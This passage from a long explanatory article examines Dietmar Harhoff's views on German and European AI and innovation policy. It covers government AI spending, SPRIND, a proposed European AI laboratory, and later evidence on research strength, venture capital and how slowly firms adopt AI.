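| Additional money provided | €3.5bn |
| Spent | €1.97bn |
| Committed but not yet spent | €1.04bn |

By the government's own count, Harhoff's fear about new money was unfounded. But more than five years after the strategy, the government had spent less than two fifths of the €5 billion and had not yet provided €1.5 billion of it.

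Later evidence better supported his complaint about medium-sized firms. In February 2024 the federal government gave parliament a broader count of its AI spending, which totalled €1.54 billion for 2022 and 2023. Of this, €730 million clearly went to research and €209 million to start-ups and small and medium-sized firms. Such firms can also benefit from research money if they take part in the projects, but the spending still favoured research, where Germany was already strong. OECD (2024), a review that three federal ministries had requested, found that German AI research was among the best in the world but that manufacturers were slower than other industries to adopt AI.

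### Pasteur's quadrant

Harhoff did not want the government to favour application over basic research. He placed modern AI research in "Pasteur's quadrant", the American political scientist Donald Stokes's category for research that aims at both basic understanding and practical use. The quadrant is part of a diagram with one axis for each aim, and is named after Louis Pasteur, whose work was fundamental to medical microbiology and immediately useful. Stokes was objecting to the older view, as Harhoff described it, that basic research came first and uses followed decades later.

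This helps to explain why private companies do so much of the research. Companies usually leave basic research to the state because the returns come late and often go to others. In AI the returns came quickly, so the large data companies built the laboratories that, according to the 2018 outline, were drawing researchers away from universities. Harhoff now doubted that these laboratories would continue to offer full academic freedom in the long run, since the companies wanted profit, often from better marketing.

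The public pays for most basic research in other fields and so has a say in its direction. Harhoff warned that it was losing that influence in AI. He wanted ministries and public funding bodies to do more, but named no sum. If the market for researchers is overfished, as he said, more public money will partly just raise their pay, at least until universities have trained more of them. His proposals for younger researchers and for recruitment abroad were therefore more useful than a general call for funding.

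Harhoff thought people were right to ask how to prevent AI from discriminating and how to make its decisions traceable. He also welcomed parliament's new commission of inquiry on AI, which the Commission of Experts had recommended in 2018. But he warned that a "world champion in ethics" without technical and scientific ability was just as questionable as a technical champion that disregarded basic rights such as privacy.

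Helge Braun, the head of the Chancellery, told the same summit that "AI made in Germany" should stand for very good systems that respected European values and the rule of law, and that this could become a trademark. Harhoff's warning is consistent with this goal, since Braun also wanted good technology. The warning applies to a country that writes principles for systems other people build. Such a country can regulate what companies sell within its borders, but it has little influence on what they choose to develop.

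### A European laboratory

Harhoff wanted to measure Europe as a whole. He said comparisons between Germany and the United States or China were of little use, because nobody could seriously expect Germany to spend as much as a country four or ten times its size. He also thought it wrong to infer German leadership from the fact that a few German scientists had played leading parts in developing the latest AI methods. Britain, Germany and France led Europe in publications, patents and contributions to software repositories, and he considered the combined starting position of the EU countries good to very good. However, markets and research were still partly divided along national lines.

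Harhoff therefore tentatively suggested a joint institution for AI like the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), a research organisation that its member states run together. The EMBL is independent of the EU, so Britain could belong to a similar AI laboratory after Brexit, which was then due in ten days. The 2018 outline had concentrated on France. Harhoff still considered France important, but complained that the government had only vague ideas about what the two countries would do together.

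Two years later, at the press briefing of March 2021, Antonio Krüger, the head of the DFKI, called the results of Franco-German cooperation very meagre. Researchers had built two European networks themselves, ELLIS for machine learning and CLAIRE for AI more broadly, and Krüger said neither had official direct funding. ELLIS had nevertheless started a European doctoral programme.

At the same briefing, Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning in Darmstadt, called for an "AI CERN", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and above all for more computing power. Harhoff had not mentioned computing power in his speech, although he and his co-authors had described the dependence on foreign hardware a year earlier. A shared laboratory would be a sensible way to pay for it, since many research groups can share one expensive computer.

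In October 2025 the European Commission presented RAISE, a virtual institute meant to pool computing power, data, researchers and funding for AI in science, with €108 million for the pilot phase. This comes closer to Harhoff's idea, but it is an EU programme without its own laboratory. In a cool reply to parliament that December, the German government said it wanted EU-level action only where it brought real added value for Europe and avoided duplication.

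### Slow ministries and SPRIND

Harhoff blamed much of the delay on how German ministries work. He said German politicians took almost four years to notice machine learning after the breakthroughs by Geoffrey Hinton and others. Google hired Hinton and his team within a few months of the publication of their work.

The dates are plausible. Hinton's group published its best-known result in image recognition in 2012, and the first of the federal machine learning programmes listed in the 2018 outline began in May 2017. But hiring a small team is much easier than starting a public programme, and Google is an unusually quick company. Germany looks better against other governments, as the OECD counts it among the first countries to adopt a national AI strategy.

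The ministries were not alone in being slow. The Commission's 2019 report said that Germany had stuck too long with symbolic AI, which uses rules and models that people write down. The DFKI, the country's best-known AI institute, had long preferred this approach, so a ministry that asked it for advice may well have heard too little about neural networks.

Still, other evidence supports Harhoff's complaint. Kersting said in 2021 that when he asked some ministries about investing in infrastructure, he heard that Germany did not really need models like GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, because Amazon's voice assistant Alexa could already do the same. Three ministries shared the lead on the AI strategy, and in 2024 the OECD called for coordination at the highest political level.

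Harhoff wanted ministries to pick up new developments faster and break down their "silo-like structures". Alternatively, he wanted new organisations that could do this better. He said that even large German companies, whose accelerator programmes he had criticised in 2018, were trying to become faster, so it was fair to ask where the accelerators of German politics were.

Harhoff was already working on one new organisation, SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. *Allez hopp!* (Wiarda, 2018) traces it to a meeting with Chancellor Merkel in early 2016. Martin Stratmann, the president of the Max Planck Society, told her about two American agencies that hold competitions for seemingly crazy ideas, such as a driverless vehicle that crosses 240 kilometres of desert. Stratmann and Harhoff convinced her, and Harhoff edited the paper that outlined a German version. On 12 March 2019,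 a week before the speech, two federal ministers made him chair of the founding commission, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *German Federal Government Installs Commission for the Establishment of a German Agency* (2019).

The founding commission for the Agentur für Sprunginnovationen (SPRIND) recommended one of its own members, the software entrepreneur Rafael Laguna de la Vera, as director and Berlin as the location. Laguna got the post, but he and the ministers chose Leipzig. The commission also asked the government to let the agency finance and run its competitions independently. Parliament gave SPRIND much greater freedom only at the end of 2023, four years after its founding.

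*Evaluation der SPRIND GmbH* (Berghäuser, Stolz and colleagues, 2025) shows how the delay hindered SPRIND. Until the new law, SPRIND could support a promising project over a longer period only by setting up a subsidiary for it. The evaluators judged these subsidiaries rather unsuitable because they were research companies without commercial business, which made it harder to bring the technology to market. SPRIND can now invest in existing companies instead. The evaluators praised its quick and flexible procedures, and the government says that teams in its competitions get a contract an average of 14 days after applying.

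By April 2026 SPRIND had funded 314 projects and dropped 172 of them because their potential for a breakthrough had not materialised, according to the Bundesregierung's *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (2026). An agency that looks for long shots can expect to drop many projects. In a survey, 81 of the 162 teams that answered had earned revenue, and the projects together took in about €71 million in 2025. The agency's budget was about €220 million in 2024. In 2018 Klaus Diepold, a professor in Munich, called the plan a burning of money because nobody can plan disruptive innovations. The figures do not settle whether he was right, since most projects are still at an early stage and the government does not calculate a financial return.

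SPRIND is also open to every technology, so it tests Harhoff's complaint about ministries more than his hopes for AI. The ministries still have some control over the agency. According to the members of parliament who asked about it, a November 2025 evaluation concluded that the research ministry's supervision of SPRIND brought no recognisable benefit. In June 2026 the ministry and SPRIND were still working on a paper about the principles of their cooperation.

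## His statements since generative AI, and how the warnings compare with current figures

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition lists Harhoff's interviews and articles, and none of his own pieces since that release has AI in its title. Most of the titles concern German innovation policy as a whole.

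| Date | Format | Title, translated where German |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Interview | "The Future Strategy is fine prose" |
| February 2024 | Interview | "Germany's image has taken considerable dents" |
| November 2024 | Opinion piece with Stefan Groß-Selbeck | "More focus on transfer in innovation policy" |
| January 2025 | Opinion piece | "Bring research and innovation together in one ministry" |
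| July 2025 | Radio interview | "From aspirin to the petrol engine: what has become of German inventiveness?" |
| October 2025 | Radio interview | "Nobel Prize in economics for innovation research: lessons for Germany" |
| November 2025 | Podcast with Rafael Laguna de la Vera | "Europe's Quest for Digital Emancipation: Possible & Necessary" |

Editors write most headlines, and a headline is a poor guide to what someone says in a long conversation. There is no evidence here that Harhoff's tone on AI has changed since 2019, or that he no longer sees AI as "prediction machines".

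His remark about "fine prose" in 2023 referred to the federal government's new strategy for research and innovation, and it recalls his criticism in 2019 that the AI strategy was too vague. His proposal of January 2025 follows one from May 2021, when he demanded in the weekly *Die Zeit* that the government restructure the entire system of research funding, under the headline "One ministry, many agencies". A single ministry would reduce the rivalry between departments that he had blamed for delays, and agencies such as SPRIND would make the system faster. The government that took office in May 2025 created a ministry for research, technology and space but gave digital policy to another new ministry, so responsibility for AI is still split between at least two.

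He has also worked on transferring research results into products, firms and public services. In October 2023 he joined the founding commission for DATI, a planned federal agency for transfer and innovation.

Harhoff gave his plainest recent warning in the July 2025 interview on the public radio station Deutschlandfunk. According to the station's summary, Germany is lagging behind in innovation, and Harhoff says this is costing prosperity. In 2018 he had spoken of a threat in the medium and long term, while by 2025 he was describing a loss already under way. But the 2025 interview was about German inventions in general, so the two statements do not cover the same subject.

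### Digital dependence

The podcast of November 2025 came closest to the question of European technology companies. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, hosted Harhoff and Laguna, the director of SPRIND. Her description, on radio.fr's *Escape Forward*, presents "digital sovereignty" as an industrial project to reduce Europe's dependence on others, without protectionism or trying to make everything at home. She calls her two guests "cage rattlers". The definition is Caffarra's, but the title describes emancipation as possible and necessary, which suggests that the guests were not there to argue against it.

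The 2018 outline had treated the subject as a smaller concern and accepted Europe's reliance on American cloud services as long as they stayed available and affordable.

He can now put such concerns directly to the government through the Chancellor's Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation, which first met on 6 November 2025. The group is meant to propose ways to strengthen research, resilience and technological sovereignty, according to the Bundestag parliamentary question *Arbeitsweise, Zusammensetzung und Ziele des „Strategiekreises für Technologie und Innovation“*. It chose AI and defence innovation as its first two topics and continued with both at its second meeting in March 2026, as the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation Consults on Artificial Intelligence and Innovation* (2026) reports. Harhoff took part, but the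 published account attributes no position on AI to him.

### The Innovation Council's five demands

In April 2026 Harhoff put his name to a broader programme. The Association of German Engineers (VDI) had set up an Innovation Council of eight people shortly before the Hannover Messe, the industrial trade fair. The other seven include the economist Veronika Grimm, the former BASF technology chief Melanie Maas-Brunner and the presidents of the VDI and the German Informatics Society. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Dietmar Harhoff on the VDI Innovation Council* (2026) lists their demands:

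1. a long-term innovation strategy, based on evidence, that outlasts a single parliament and sets clear priorities
2. faster procedures, less bureaucracy, and more room to test new technology under real conditions
3. long-term investment, and better conditions for scaling up innovations in Germany
4. education and a labour market geared to innovation, with lifelong learning and retraining
5. a leading role in key technologies such as AI, microelectronics, biotechnology and robotics, with competitive conditions and enough energy

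This is a joint text, and none of the wording is identifiably Harhoff's. Much of it agrees with his earlier statements. He called for retraining in 2019 and for growth capital in 2016 and 2018. The announcement gives no sums or deadlines, a weakness he had also found in the government's AI strategy.

The council wants Germany to "regain" a leading role in AI, which implies that it once had one. Harhoff had questioned the case for that view in his 2019 speech.

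In 2016, Harhoff hoped that common European data protection rules would reduce uncertainty. The council now asks for less bureaucracy, including an end to "gold-plating", the practice of adding national requirements to EU rules. These positions are compatible, because a company that sells in ten countries benefits from having only one rule to learn and loses that benefit if each country adds its own conditions. The council goes further by asking for experimental clauses, which let companies try out a technology under relaxed rules.

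Harhoff's research suggests that simpler rules will not be enough. In early 2026 he, Michael Rose and Jörg Hoffmann published a study on signatures. The press reported in its headline that cutting bureaucracy fails in this area because most people do not know their digital rights. If so, many people will keep signing on paper even if parliament abolishes the requirement to do so.

### Is the research still good?

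*Innovation Indicator 2025* (2025), an international comparison of innovation systems, finds that Germany generates new knowledge efficiently but is much less successful at commercialising it, which supports both parts of Harhoff's central claim.

However, efficiency measures output relative to spending, so a rival that spends heavily can still pull ahead of an efficient Germany. A country that gets 40 good papers from €10 million is twice as efficient as one that gets 100 from €50 million, but the second country publishes more. Rivals do seem to be pulling ahead. According to a Bundestag paper on the government's Hightech Agenda, Germany is falling further behind direct competitors in publications and patents in several key technologies, including AI. In the Global Innovation Index, which combines many indicators, Germany fell from 8th place in 2023 to 9th in 2024 and 11th in 2025.

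The Commission of Experts had seen the start of this in 2018, in its count of AI conference papers. In February 2024, almost five years after Harhoff had left the Commission, it warned that Germany and the EU were falling behind in developing AI, according to the Stifterverband's press release *Schlüsseltechnologie künstliche Intelligenz* (2024). It is still fair to call the quality of German research good, but in AI, research now needs attention as well as the commercial side.

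Patents give a similar picture. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland*, a paper for the state development bank KfW, Zimmermann (2024) calls Germany's position mixed and says a central weakness is that the country is not established as a supplier of AI. He puts the leading countries' share of the world's AI patents at nearly five times Germany's. If the comparison is with the United States, a gap of that size is to be expected, because the US economy is about six times as large as Germany's. Harhoff raised the same objection in 2019 to comparing Germany with much larger countries. Patents also miss a good deal of AI, since developers often publish new methods or keep them secret.

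Some of Germany's commercialisation figures are also good. In October 2025 the Max Planck Society's *Europe's cutting-edge research as a driver of innovation* reported that Germany had 398 start-ups with patents, the third-highest number in Europe, and that 367 of them had links to German research institutions. One is PreOmics, which grew out of a Max Planck research group near Munich and supplies biomedical laboratories worldwide with tools for studying proteins. In the same article Harhoff praised the Max Planck Society for having "actively supported entrepreneurs and start-ups for several years" and pointed to its latest spin-off figures.

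He was praising his own employer, and third place is modest for Europe's largest economy. A patent also shows only that a start-up owns an invention, while his main concern has been what happens to start-ups once they need to grow.

The weakness extends beyond Germany. At the Falling Walls science summit in Berlin in November 2024, speakers complained unusually loudly that Europe fails to make economic use of its research. Science|Business' *Falling Walls* (2024) reported this under the phrase "Top in science, flop in innovation", and Harhoff contributed to the article. If most of Europe has the same problem, German federalism and the country's preference for mechanical engineering can explain only part of it. Shared causes, such as divided markets and a shortage of large investors, become more plausible.

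### Growth capital

Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on how innovation drives growth, agrees with Harhoff on venture capital. He also thinks Europe trails the United States and China in AI. In July 2026 he named venture capital and better research funding among the remedies, according to DW's *AI* (2026). Like the 2018 outline, his list treats money for research and money for companies as complementary, which makes sense if the research itself is losing ground.

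Economists agree that young companies in Germany lack money to grow, but this does not show how large the shortage is. The shortage could explain Germany's weakness as a supplier of AI, but that weakness may also have causes that more public money for start-ups would not fix. German customers may buy too little AI from start-ups, or foreign groups may buy the best companies early, after which their products no longer count as German.

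The strongest evidence for Harhoff's claim would be companies that had a working product and paying customers but failed to find investors for their next, larger funding round.

### How firms use AI

Evidence since ChatGPT's release broadly supports Harhoff on the use of AI. Three years after the release, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *3 Jahre ChatGPT* concluded that the expected upheaval had not happened across the German economy and that adoption of large language models was still rather slow and experimental. The foundation, which is close to the Christian Democrats, interviewed practitioners in fields such as interpreting, journalism and hospital medicine.

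This is striking because trying out AI has become much cheaper since 2018. The expensive part comes after the trial, when a firm has to check the system's answers and change how people work.

Researchers have adopted AI faster than companies. In December 2025 the news service Research Professional reported, in a headline about a study from Harhoff's institute, that researchers at leading German institutes were "widely" using AI. The contrast fits Harhoff's general argument, though a scientist can start using AI on their own, while a manufacturer usually needs several departments to agree.

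None of this proves his more specific claim that *small* firms are the ones adopting late. Slow adoption across the economy could equally mean that large companies are slow too, as they were with cloud computing in 2014.

The evidence supports Harhoff's 2016 view that nobody had shown Germans to be unusually cautious less well. The Commission's 2024 report named doubts and uncertainty as obstacles to firms' use of AI. That finding is compatible with his view, since a manager who does not know whether a use of AI is legal has a reason to wait that has nothing to do with national character. But this kind of uncertainty looks like a larger obstacle than his emphasis on skills and start-ups suggests.

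In 2024 the Commission proposed building a strong "AI ecosystem", a term Harhoff and his co-authors had used six years earlier. After five years of the government's AI strategy, such an ecosystem either did not exist or was too weak to compete. The Commission made AI a core theme again in 2026. *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (EFI, 2026) covers the development and use of AI together, in both Germany and Europe, much as Harhoff had recommended in 2019. For the same report, the Commission ordered a study of how to strengthen both in Europe, *Wege zur Stärkung der Forschung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Europa* (Weber, Dachs and colleagues, 2026). The research institutes that carried out the study are solely responsible for it.

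### The view from an AI laboratory

Kristian Kersting, the Darmstadt professor who called for an "AI CERN" in 2021, is more confident. "We are at the very forefront of research", he said in a March 2025 interview (Lüber, 2025), and he saw a European strength in concrete AI applications for business. The interview appeared in a friendly setting, deutschland.de, a portal that presents Germany to readers abroad. But Kersting does not defend official policy, as his complaints about the ministries in 2021 show.

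His view of research barely contradicts Harhoff's, since Harhoff has always said that German research is good. It is harder to reconcile with the parliamentary paper on publications and patents, but a country can have several leading research groups and still produce a shrinking share of the world's papers.

Harhoff and Kersting disagree mainly about companies. If Europe is strong in industrial applications, as Kersting claims, then Harhoff's view of firms that have machine data but don't know what to do with it is too gloomy, at least for the better ones. Both can be right, because Kersting is describing what capable companies achieve, while Harhoff has worried most about the many that have not started.

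Kersting's point leaves open who earns the money, the question Harhoff's example of the networked thermostat was about. A German machine builder may use an American language model to diagnose faults better than any competitor, but it pays the model's developer for every query. How exposed it is to that developer depends on how easily it can switch to another model and whether it keeps control of the data from its machines.
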